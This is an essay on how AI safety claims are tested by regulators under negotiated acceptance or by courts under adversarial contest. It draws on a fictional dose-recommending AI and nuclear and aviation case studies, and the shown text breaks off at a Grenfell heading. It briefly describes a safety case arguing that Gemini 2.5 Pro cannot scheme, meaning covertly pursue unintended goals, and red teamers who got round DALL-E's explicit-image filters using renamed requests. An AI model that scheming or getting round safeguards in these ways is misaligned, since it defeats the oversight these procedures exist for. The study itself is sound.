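# How AI safety claims fare under negotiated acceptance and under adversarial contest

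## What are negotiated acceptance and adversarial contest?

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system is safe in some specified respect, made so that others will rely on it. There are two broad ways to test one. In negotiated acceptance, a reviewer and the developer exchange evidence and revise the claim until the reviewer accepts or rejects it. In an adversarial contest, a party that gains from defeating the claim attacks it with evidence, arguments or tests. Britain's nuclear regulator mostly uses negotiated acceptance, while American civil courts use adversarial contest.

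Suppose a company sells an AI system that recommends drug doses to hospital doctors. It tells hospitals that the system recommends a dangerous dose less than once in 2,000 prescriptions. This example is fictional, but the procedures below are modelled on real ones.

### The claim before a regulator

Say the company needs approval from a regulator that works as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does when a vendor brings it a new reactor design. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) sets out three steps. In the first, which takes about a year, ONR and the vendor agree on the scope and timetable. For the dosing system, the company and its regulator would agree which drugs, patients and software version the review covers. In the second step, which also takes about a year, ONR looks for anything that would rule the design out. In the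 third, which takes about two years, it assesses the detailed evidence by reading a sample, chosen mainly from the areas where a weakness would matter most. The vendor pays ONR's costs throughout.

The main thing the company hands over is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case has four parts, so the dosing company would need an objective (fewer than one dangerous dose in 2,000), evidence (such as test results), an argument for why that evidence establishes the objective, and a scope (these hospitals, these drugs, this version). According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed. The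 company bears the burden of proof, since the system is assumed to be unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

The regulator's staff read the case looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step or a piece of evidence. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions, where the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building and challenging safety cases, distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence is too weak to support a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is wrong. If the dosing company tested its system only on adult prescriptions, that would undercut any claim about children. A hospital log showing four dangerous doses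 in 1,000 prescriptions would rebut the claim, or at least cast serious doubt on it.

ONR sorts its questions by how much is at stake. A query asks for clarification and implies no fault. An observation points to a possible shortfall that needs new work, and an issue is a shortfall serious enough to block approval. The dosing company might answer an observation about children by running new tests, changing the software, or dropping children from the claim. ONR alone then decides whether to confirm that the design is acceptable, give an interim confirmation with a list of problems still to resolve, or give no confirmation. It publishes its assessment reports with commercial and security details removed, and the vendor must post much of its own case online for public comment. A confirmation lasts ten years, unless new information undermines it sooner.

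### The claim in court

Suppose the same claim is contested in an American federal court, where a patient who received ten times the right dose on the system's recommendation is suing the company. She begins with a complaint, which according to US Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's own outline, must describe her injury, explain how the defendant caused it and ask the court for a remedy. She therefore frames the question, and hers is narrower than the regulator's. She wants the court to find that this company is responsible for this overdose. The figure of one in 2,000 is relevant because she alleges that the hospital would never have bought the system without that figure.

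The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data or source code. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged (such as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer) or the request is disproportionate to the case. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial. The patient's lawyers can request what the company's engineers wrote to each other, whereas the regulator read mostly what the company had written for a regulator.

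But they may not be free to show it to anyone else. Reagan (2012) explains in *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for federal judges, that courts often order the parties to keep such material confidential. For trade secrets, a court can even let the patient's lawyer see a document but forbid the lawyer to show it to the patient.

Both sides will probably call expert witnesses. Most witnesses testify to what they know firsthand, but an expert may give an opinion based on knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires the side calling the expert to first satisfy the judge that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The patient's statistician might argue that the company's test was too small to support its figure, while the company's statistician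 might argue that it was large enough.

A jury then decides, or a judge if neither side wants a jury. The patient has to show that her account is more likely true than not. The regulator required the company to prove its system safe, but in court the burden of proof is on the patient, so the company can win by leaving the matter in doubt.

The parties to a lawsuit can settle at any time, and very few cases go all the way to trial, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*, a fact sheet for people considering a suit. A settlement ends a lawsuit or an investigation by agreement, without a ruling on the disputed facts. Reagan explains that the public is strongly presumed to have access to evidence admitted at trial, but has no right to discovery material that nobody filed with the court. If the dosing company settles early, it may be able to keep its error logs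 private and leave its figure of one in 2,000 in the brochure.

| | Negotiated acceptance | Adversarial contest (in court) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence? | The reviewer, who samples what the developer submits and can ask for more | Both sides, including internal records obtained in discovery; judge and jury see what the sides present |
| Who frames the question? | Reviewer and developer, by agreement | The attacker, in the complaint |
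| Who bears the burden of proof? | The developer | The attacker |
| Who decides? | The reviewer | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle |
| What becomes public? | The reviewer's reports and much of the safety case, with redactions | Usually the evidence used at trial, but not unfiled discovery |
| When does it end? | On acceptance, interim acceptance, refusal or withdrawal | On a ruling, or on a settlement at any point before one |

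### Between the two ends

Negotiated acceptance and adversarial contest are the ends of a range, and much of what happens in AI falls between them. A regulator can be hostile. ONR's procedure doesn't require it to be friendly, and it can commission its own analysis of a design and charge the vendor for it. Reviewers can also try to break a safety case outside court. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers of the most capable AI systems bring in outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the argument.

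Six outside reviewers did something close to this with a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with the company, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They listed defeaters and drew up counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer has not shown its system to be safe. Their approach was adversarial, but they had no power of discovery, and they could not tell from the published documents whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

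Red teams fall between negotiated acceptance and adversarial contest for a different reason. A red team is a group of testers who try to make a system fail, as a determined attacker would. In an interview for *Organization Matters* (2025), one tester at an outside firm described the work as "simulating adversarial hackers". But AI developers typically collaborate in the testing, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) includes that collaboration in its working definition of red teaming.

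*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which OpenAI chooses the testers, decides which version of the model they get, writes their instructions and usually sets the format of their reports. Such a team can still find real faults. Red teamers working on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got round its defences against sexually explicit pictures by asking for things that look similar but have different names, and the company strengthened the defences before release. Unlike the patient in the lawsuit, a hired red team does not choose the question and gets no damages if the safety claim is refuted.

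### Six kinds of claim

The dosing company's claim is about a frequency. AI developers make other kinds too, and the kinds call for different evidence.

- A measured-result claim is that a system got a stated result on a stated test under stated conditions. The dosing company might report that its system agreed with a panel of pharmacists on 1,960 of 2,000 test prescriptions.
- A rate claim is that failures occur less often than a stated frequency, or less often than with human operators. "Less than one dangerous dose in 2,000 prescriptions" is a rate claim.
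- An inability claim is that a system cannot do a given harmful thing. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.
- A safeguard claim is that protections will hold against people who try to misuse the system, for instance that an image generator's filters will stop users from making sexually explicit pictures.
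- A process claim is that the developer carried out certain tests or followed a certain policy, such as having outside experts test a model before release.
- An overall risk judgement is that the total risk of some grave harm is low or acceptable. Barrett and colleagues work with the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

Overall risk judgements are often vague about what would count as unacceptable, but they can be precise. In a safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

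A developer's claim can be hard to classify. Google DeepMind presented its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro as one about inability, but assumed that people would oversee the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) objects that this arguably makes it a claim about control. The difference matters to a customer, who gets the model without the developer's oversight, because a genuine inability claim would hold even if nobody oversaw the model.

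A process claim can be mistaken for a claim that the system is safe. The dosing company may have run every test it promised and still have a dangerous system. Buhl and colleagues therefore insist that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, with the tests serving as evidence.

### Surviving and being true

A claim survives a procedure if people still rely on it afterwards, whether unchanged or in a narrower form. The dosing claim survives in a narrower form if the regulator accepts it for adults only, and it survives unchanged if the patient settles and hospitals go on relying on the figure. Neither outcome establishes that the system gives a dangerous dose less than once in 2,000 prescriptions.

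A procedure can pass a false claim or reject a true one, and both can easily happen even when everyone is honest. Suppose the regulator will accept the dosing claim only if the system gets through 2,000 fresh prescriptions without a dangerous dose. A system that gives one dangerous dose in 1,000, twice the rate the company claims, has a 13.5% chance of passing (0.999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times). A system that gives only one in 10,000, a fifth of the claimed rate, still has an 18% chance of failing.

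A stricter test makes one error less likely but the other more likely. If the regulator requires 5,000 clean prescriptions, the bad system's chance of passing drops below 1%, but the good system's chance of failing rises to 39%. To reduce both errors, the regulator needs a much longer test that tolerates a few failures, which costs more.

The right balance depends partly on who should suffer from the mistakes. Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, wrote that a standard of proof serves "to allocate the risk of error between the litigants". In an ordinary civil suit over money, the two sides share that risk roughly equally, while in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of it by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A regulator that presumes a system unsafe also allocates risk, since it will reject some good systems in order to approve fewer bad ones. With the dosing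 system, patients suffer when a false claim passes, while the company suffers when a true claim fails, as do any patients whom the system would have spared a human doctor's mistake.

Small doubts add up in a long argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks that had seven components, far fewer than a full safety case has. They calculated that a reviewer would have to be 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the whole fragment, assuming the components are independent.

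Some claims survive or fall for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as what happens when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. A false claim can also go unchallenged in court because nobody with an injury, a lawyer and enough money sues. Other claims are withdrawn before any verdict. Vendors pulled two of the first four reactor designs out of ONR's process partway through, and a withdrawal is not a finding that a design was unsafe.

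## Why might either procedure be expected to find the truth?

A regulator and a jury must both rely on people who want a particular answer. In the dosing case, the company knows the most about the system and has the most to lose. Economists have modelled when a decision maker can still learn the truth from such people, and most of their models concern contest. The theory behind negotiated acceptance comes mainly from scholars of regulation, and it depends on the company and the regulator expecting to meet again.

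### When do interested parties reveal what they know?

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common assumption that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that competition may be unnecessary for this if the decision maker thinks strategically and knows enough about the subject and about what the parties want. The result assumes that the parties can hide evidence but can't fake it, and that the decision maker can check whatever they produce.

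Suppose the dosing company knows its system's error rate, which is one in 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000, and can prove it for free. If the rate were one in 5,000, the company would disclose it, so a regulator that hears nothing can rule that rate out. A company with a rate of one in 2,000 should then disclose too, since silence would suggest that its system is one of the two worse ones. The same reasoning applies to one in 1,000. Only a company with the worst rate has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the regulator can infer from silence that the rate is one in 500.

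This reasoning fails if the decision maker doesn't know what evidence to expect. A hospital manager who reads the company's brochure may not notice that it includes no tests on children. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that an unsophisticated decision maker learns only what someone shows them, so they benefit from hearing parties with conflicting interests. If the company hides the results for children, a rival may produce them.

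Even so, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to lead an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker to the truth. It helps most when the parties' interests are sharply opposed. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, full revelation requires that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A competitor that sells a similar dosing system would reveal a fault found only in the company's software, but might keep quiet about one that all such systems share.

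A party that wants the truth known also needs access to the evidence and the means to present it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding another informed party can leave the decision maker worse off. Each party expects the other's evidence, on average, to bring the decision maker closer to its own view, so each has less reason to disclose its own evidence.

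### Why might two advocates search harder than one investigator?

In the cases so far, the evidence already existed and somebody only had to produce it, but often somebody has to look for it first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two people with opposite aims may search more thoroughly than one neutral investigator. It is easier to verify a decision than the information behind it, so the decision maker has to reward searchers according to the decision. A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides is then rewarded as if they had found nothing, because the two pieces cancel out.

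To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose a hospital uses the dosing system on some wards and must choose whether to extend it, withdraw it or leave things as they are. Finding only evidence of safety would justify extending it, and finding only evidence of danger would justify withdrawing it. Looking for either kind of evidence costs $1,000 and has a 40% chance of success. The hospital pays its investigator only if it extends or withdraws the system, because an investigator who was also paid when nothing changed could earn the fee by doing nothing.

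An investigator who looks for one kind of evidence has a 40% chance of earning the fee. One who looks for both earns it only by finding exactly one kind, which happens 48% of the time. The extra search raises the chance by eight percentage points, so the fee must be $12,500 to make that search worth $1,000. On average, the hospital pays $6,000 for $2,000 worth of work. If each search had a better than 50% chance of success, the extra search would reduce the investigator's chance of earning the fee, and no fee would make it worthwhile.

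Now suppose the hospital hires one advocate for extending the system and another for withdrawing it, and pays each only for winning. Each wins 24% of the time, by finding evidence when the other doesn't. A fee of about $4,170 per win is enough to make both search, so the hospital pays $2,000 in total on average, a third of the price of the same work under the previous arrangement.

Regulators don't usually earn a fee for each decision, but Tirole (1993) argues in *The Internal Organization of Government* that they face a similar problem. Government officials have weak financial incentives, so they care a lot about their careers, which they build around a mission. A mission that balances several goals may not be in an official's own interest, even if it would be best for society.

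Palumbo argues in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems* that advocates monitor each other, which reduces the scope for manipulating evidence and works better than penalties for manipulation that is discovered. But Beniers and colleagues point out that an advocate may stop looking for evidence once the opponent finds some, because the best remaining outcome is a draw. Taking turns helps, but it makes the decision slower or the search less complete. This happens in budgeting when a spending ministry makes its case and the finance ministry then looks for cuts, and a safety case followed by a counter-case has the same structure.

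All of this assumes that nobody can forge evidence and that there is evidence to find. If no available test could show whether a system has a dangerous ability, paying two advocates to look will not help.

### What if neither side can prove its point?

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure was strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator knew as much, on average, as the two parties. This is because an arbitrator who places the burden of proof well can learn even from an inconclusive contest.

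Suppose the dosing claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the company can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, the patient can prove that 30% of the time. When neither has proof, there is an 87.5% chance that the claim is false, because a company with a true claim could usually have proved it. An arbitrator who rejects every claim the company fails to prove is wrong only when the claim is true but unproven, which happens in 5% of all cases. By comparison, a lone investigator with a 60% chance of finding proof whether the claim is true or false (the average of 90% and 30%) has to guess in 40% of cases and so gets 20% of all cases wrong.

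However, the burden of proof has to fall on the right party. In an American civil suit it falls on the patient. If the arbitrator accepts the claim whenever she can't disprove it, 70% of false claims pass, and the arbitrator gets 35% of all cases wrong, far more than the lone investigator. Discovery is meant to help by giving her access to the company's files. If that raised her chance of proving a false claim false from 30% to 70%, the error rate would drop to 15%. Still, with these numbers the best arrangement is a contest in which the developer bears the burden, as it does before a regulator like ONR.

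Other models are less favourable to contest. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare the advantage of the parties' better information with that of an ideal investigator's neutrality. In their model, a court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the investigator averages a sample, and neither regime is better in every case. A court might do badly because a single freak test result can be one side's best evidence but has little effect on an average. The experts who present that evidence may also lean towards the side that pays them.

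Each of these lone investigators differs somewhat from the regulator in negotiated acceptance, who lets the developer revise its case. So even if contest always beat neutral investigation in a model, we could not conclude that contest beats negotiation.

### A laboratory test

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek tested the two kinds of fact-finding in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Volunteers played out disputes in which one party knew a decisive fact that would hurt its own case. The parties ran the questioning under the adversarial rules, and the judge ran it under the inquisitorial rules. The experimenters also varied whether the other party had a clue about the hidden fact or no idea what it was.

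The adversarial procedure brought out the hidden fact more often than the judge's questioning did when the opponent had a clue, but less often when the opponent had none.

It is hard to cross-examine someone about a problem you have never heard of. The patient in the dosing case knows that she received ten times the right dose, so her lawyers know to ask about misplaced decimal points. They have much less chance of uncovering a fault that makes the system recommend slightly too much of a common painkiller, because no single patient would notice it. A regulator with a standard list of questions might find that fault.

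The experiment provides only limited evidence on such a broad question. The experimenters assigned the disputes, so nobody had to decide whether to sue, and the study did not examine settlement or the cost of a trial. Outside the laboratory, these factors often determine whether a contest takes place.

### The price of a contest

The political scientist Robert Kagan coined the term "adversarial legalism" for the American habit of making policy and resolving disputes through formal legal battles that the parties and their lawyers drive. In Western European courts, judges gather most of the facts. *Do Lawyers Cause Adversarial Legalism?* (Kagan, 1993) describes the American method as more costly and less predictable. Several surveys and experiments found that lawyers and insurance managers put widely different settlement values on civil cases.

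Cost and delay push most people to settle, even if that means giving up a valid claim or defence. The dosing company might pay to end a lawsuit it deserves to win, and the patient might accept a small sum for a case she would have won. Either settlement would leave the safety claim untested. But Kagan also writes that adversarial legalism lets ordinary citizens challenge powerful institutions and can "pry open the files of corporate product designers".

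By 2002, Kagan had concluded in *Adversarial Legalism* that the American adversarial style does more harm than good. *American Adversarialism*, Kritzer's 2004 review of the book, accepted that the style is distinctive but found its net harm unproven and some of the supporting claims exaggerated. Kagan had written that the average trial was far shorter in 1960. Kritzer checked the federal figures and found that the median trial took one day in 1960 and two days in 2000, which is longer but not dramatically so.

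Money affects who wins a dispute as well as who brings one. Demougin and Deffains found in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that an adversarial system always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. An inquisitorial system may still be better because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas in an adversarial system each party can investigate only as much as its wealth allows. A patient suing a large AI developer would face this limit unless her lawyers could finance the case.

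### Candour in exchange for leniency

Negotiated acceptance might be expected to find the truth because the developer usually knows more than anyone else about its system's faults. If the developer volunteers them, nobody has to spend years uncovering them. The difficulty is ensuring that the developer benefits from being candid.

The political scientist John Scholz proposed an answer in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), which treats regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A firm can comply or evade, and a regulator can enforce the rules flexibly or to the letter. If they meet only once, the firm does better by evading and the regulator by enforcing to the letter, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they keep meeting, each can return the other's cooperation and punish a betrayal the next time.

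Openness about a safety claim works much the same way. Suppose the dosing company knows that its system makes more mistakes with children. If it admits this and the regulator gives it time to fix the fault, the review is worth $3 million to the company. If it hides the fault from a lenient regulator, the review is worth $5 million. Once the regulator discovers the deception, it is strict in every later review, each worth only $1 million.

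In a one-off review, the company hides the fault. If the regulator always discovers the deception before the next review, the company is better off being candid as long as each review has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. That minimum rises to 80% if the regulator has only a one in four chance of discovering the deception between reviews, and to 91% if it has a one in ten chance. With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the chance of discovery.

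Negotiated acceptance can be expected to find the truth only if the regulator can catch lies and the company expects to deal with it again. A nuclear vendor facing years of assessment probably expects this, but a start-up that hopes to sell itself next year does not. Outside reviewers of AI systems often see too little to catch many lies.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave a fuller theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommend that a regulator start with persuasion and escalate only if the firm doesn't cooperate. They arrange the options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. The regulator should use persuasion most of the time, but it can do so only because the firm faces a credible threat of harsher measures. A voluntary reviewer who can't delay or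 block a product can only persuade.

Leniency may also affect how hard a company looks for faults. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to investigate too closely, because a jury may read what its engineers write down. A company that expects a fair hearing from its regulator has less to fear from investigating. But a candid company can only disclose what it already knows. The dosing company may sincerely but wrongly believe that its system is safe for children, and a friendly regulator may then agree with it on a false claim. An opponent who gains from finding the fault has a stronger reason to keep searching.

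### Does repeated dealing breed capture?

One objection is that regulators and companies who meet year after year may become too friendly. Capture occurs when a regulator starts to serve the industry it regulates. Tirole attributes it to agency officials knowing more about the industry than the politicians they answer to, which lets them slant their reports in favour of an interest group. The hope of a private-sector job can also influence them.

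Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that encourage cooperation, such as repeated contact and discretion, also encourage capture. Their remedy is to give a public interest group all the information that the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations and the same power to sue or prosecute. In the dosing case, this could be a patients' association. The group would add a potential adversary to the cooperative process, although it could be captured too.

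Courts have a similar problem, because a contest between unequal advocates can favour the better-connected side, whatever the evidence. In *The Law and Economics of Lawyers*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied former judges in China who had left the bench to practise law. Their clients' win rate was 8–23% higher in otherwise identical lawsuits. The researchers compared the lawyers' results in their home courts and elsewhere, and concluded that both skill and connections probably contributed.

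### How likely is a surviving claim to be true?

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that developers make 1,000 safety claims, of which 200 are false. A lenient procedure rejects half of the false claims and 2% of the true ones, while a strict procedure rejects 90% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. A negotiation could be lenient or strict, and so could a contest.

| | Lenient procedure | Strict procedure |
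|---|---|---|
| False claims that survive | 100 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| True claims that fail | 16 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| Chance that a surviving claim is true | 89% | 97% |
| Chance that a failed claim is true | 14% | 57% |

If you only care about whether you can trust a surviving claim, the strict procedure is better. But a claim that fails it is more likely to be true than false, so failing is only weak evidence against a system. The strict procedure rejects 80 more false claims than the lenient one, but also 224 more true ones, or 2.8 true claims for each false one. It is worth using if accepting a false claim does more than 2.8 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That seems likely for a system that might kill patients, but may not be for a claim that a chatbot rarely gives rude answers.

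The balance also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. If half were false, 66% of the claims that survived the lenient procedure would be true, compared with 88% for the strict one. The strict procedure would reject 0.7 true claims for each extra false claim it caught. If only 2% were false, it would reject 34 true claims for each extra false claim it caught.

The calculation leaves out the possibility of changing a claim. A reviewer who persuades the dosing company to drop children from its claim may turn a false claim into a true one, which is better than passing or rejecting the original.

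It also assumes that every claim goes through the procedure, which is realistic for a regulator whose approval is compulsory, but not for a court. Suppose the strict procedure is a lawsuit, and opponents sue over only 100 of the 1,000 claims, chosen at random. Then 81% of the claims still standing are true, barely more than the 80% at the start. Opponents would presumably choose better than chance, but even if half of the claims they attacked were false, the figure would rise only to 84%, and 155 of the 200 false claims would still be standing, 150 of them because nobody had sued.

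## What has cooperative review caught and missed in other industries?

Reviewers in the nuclear, aviation, defence and construction industries have worked with developers on safety claims for decades. British nuclear inspectors found a serious weakness in a reactor at the design stage. But other reviewers accepted a model of airliner that crashed twice, a military aircraft that caught fire in flight, and flammable materials that were later used on a tower block.

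### The EPR reactor

In 2007, Britain's nuclear regulator began assessing the EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and Areva wanted to build in England. The regulator was then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011.

A reactor's control systems run it in normal conditions, and its protection systems act when something goes wrong, for instance by shutting it down. The protection system must keep working if a control system fails. The EPR's main protection system ran on one computer platform and its backup on another, but the same company had originally developed both platforms, and the reactor's systems exchanged a lot of data. Some less important systems could send instructions to the main protection system, although British practice normally lets data flow only from the protection system to less important ones.

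In April 2009, HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009) warned the companies that these problems could stop the regulator from accepting the design. It also challenged their reliability figures. EDF and Areva claimed that the main protection system would fail once in 100,000 times it was needed, and the backup once in 10,000. On these figures, both would fail together once in a billion times. HSE thought the individual figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate", since nuclear standards normally allow no claim better than one in 10,000 for such a system. For Sizewell B, an existing British reactor, the combined claim was one in 10 million, and one of the reactor's two systems was not computerised.

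Multiplying the two failure rates gives the right answer only if the systems fail independently. If 1% of the main system's failures came from a bug that the backup shared, both systems would fail together at least once in every 10 million times, 100 times as often as the companies claimed.

When EDF and Areva tried more modest figures, the estimated risk from the reactor came close to HSE's basic safety levels or exceeded them, so the design itself had to change. HSE suggested a backup that used no computers and pointed out that the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland already had one, which made it hard to argue that the idea was impractical. In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators stated publicly, in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence.

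The companies agreed that data would flow only out of the main protection system, with any exceptions justified case by case. They also agreed to add displays and manual controls of the highest safety class. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) gives the reliability claims before and after the exchange, from which the combined figure can be calculated by multiplication.

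| System | Original claim: fails once in | Revised claim: fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Computerised backup | 10,000 | 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | (not in the design) | 1,000 |
| All of them, if they fail independently | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The combined figure is the same but easier to defend, because neither computerised system needs a better figure than the standards allow, and the third system has no software for a bug to disable. ONR still doubted that the three systems were fully independent, because they shared equipment for processing sensor signals, and a fault in that equipment might disable them all. EDF and Areva later proposed using more than one kind of signal-processing equipment.

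The revised claim for the main protection system is also modest enough to test. The companies planned 46,500 statistical tests on one of its four divisions. A system that fails once in 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of passing them all, so passing them all would be good evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. Testing a claim of one failure in a billion to the same standard would take about 4.6 billion tests.

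HSE closed its objection in November 2010, before the companies had finished the work. It downgraded the remaining points to a level that would not necessarily threaten acceptance, according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. ONR gave interim confirmation in December 2011, with 31 issues outstanding across the whole reactor, and full confirmation on 13 December 2012. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) reports that the design included 82 changes by then.

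ONR's acceptance was limited because its inspectors had read only a sample of the safety case, and EDF and Areva had not yet done the detailed design. ONR therefore left a list of findings for the reactor's future operator to resolve, some before equipment reached the site and others before the reactor received fuel.

The changes were also expensive. In January 2024, the EDF subsidiary building two EPRs at Hinkley Point C announced that it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR (2024) reviewed the regulator's own influence on the design and could not identify what all 7,000 changes were. It accepted that the non-computerised backup had required a lot of work, extra building space and more cooling, and that the effort had exceeded the companies' estimates. British law would have let the companies argue that the cost was grossly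 disproportionate to the benefit, but they never did. ONR was judging its own conduct, so it had a reason to play down how much of the cost it had caused. It also found that the backup would still work if hackers took over the reactor's computers, a benefit that has grown since 2012.

HSE rejected the claim because the companies, which bore the burden of proof, could not support it. Nobody has shown that the original design would have failed, so the claim may have been true, but nobody could have known that before relying on it.

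### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. In 2019 it asked a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The panel's report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had delegated a high share of the approvals and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The report did not condemn delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise.

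Boeing was partly responsible for this. The company wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, a group of employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to more certification work and more training. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they decided to keep calling it MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. They checked the plan with a colleague whose job was to represent the FAA's interests, and the colleague agreed.

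That report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, acknowledged that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing had called MCAS new in some of the material it gave the FAA. But the information was scattered among groups that had little contact with each other, so few people at the agency could see what it meant as a whole.

Boeing designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed and later adapted it for low speeds. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents about the changes, which significantly increased the software's ability to lower the nose. The international panel also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessment.

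FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the revision, but certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to Courthouse News. The Seattle Times reported that the FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash.

A Boeing employee, acting on the FAA's behalf, approved a false description of MCAS as a minor addition. The safety assessment also got through, though it falsely described a weaker system than the one Boeing put in the aircraft. In March 2016, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing did not tell the agency that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had judged the situation catastrophic.

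The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. A claim that they had followed the process would have been true, even though the aircraft was dangerous.

Boeing continued to influence its reviewer after the crashes. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

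### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct.

BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years for the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated what went wrong. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but had given the ministry the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's project team did not look closely enough to notice, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

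The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years, and the people involved assumed it was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and the RAF would not have lost the aircraft.

The false claim went unchallenged at the handover, when BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ agreed that the work was finished. Unlike the FAA's certification engineers, the ministry and QinetiQ could have found the problem by reading what BAE had written.

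### The Grenfell Tower certificates

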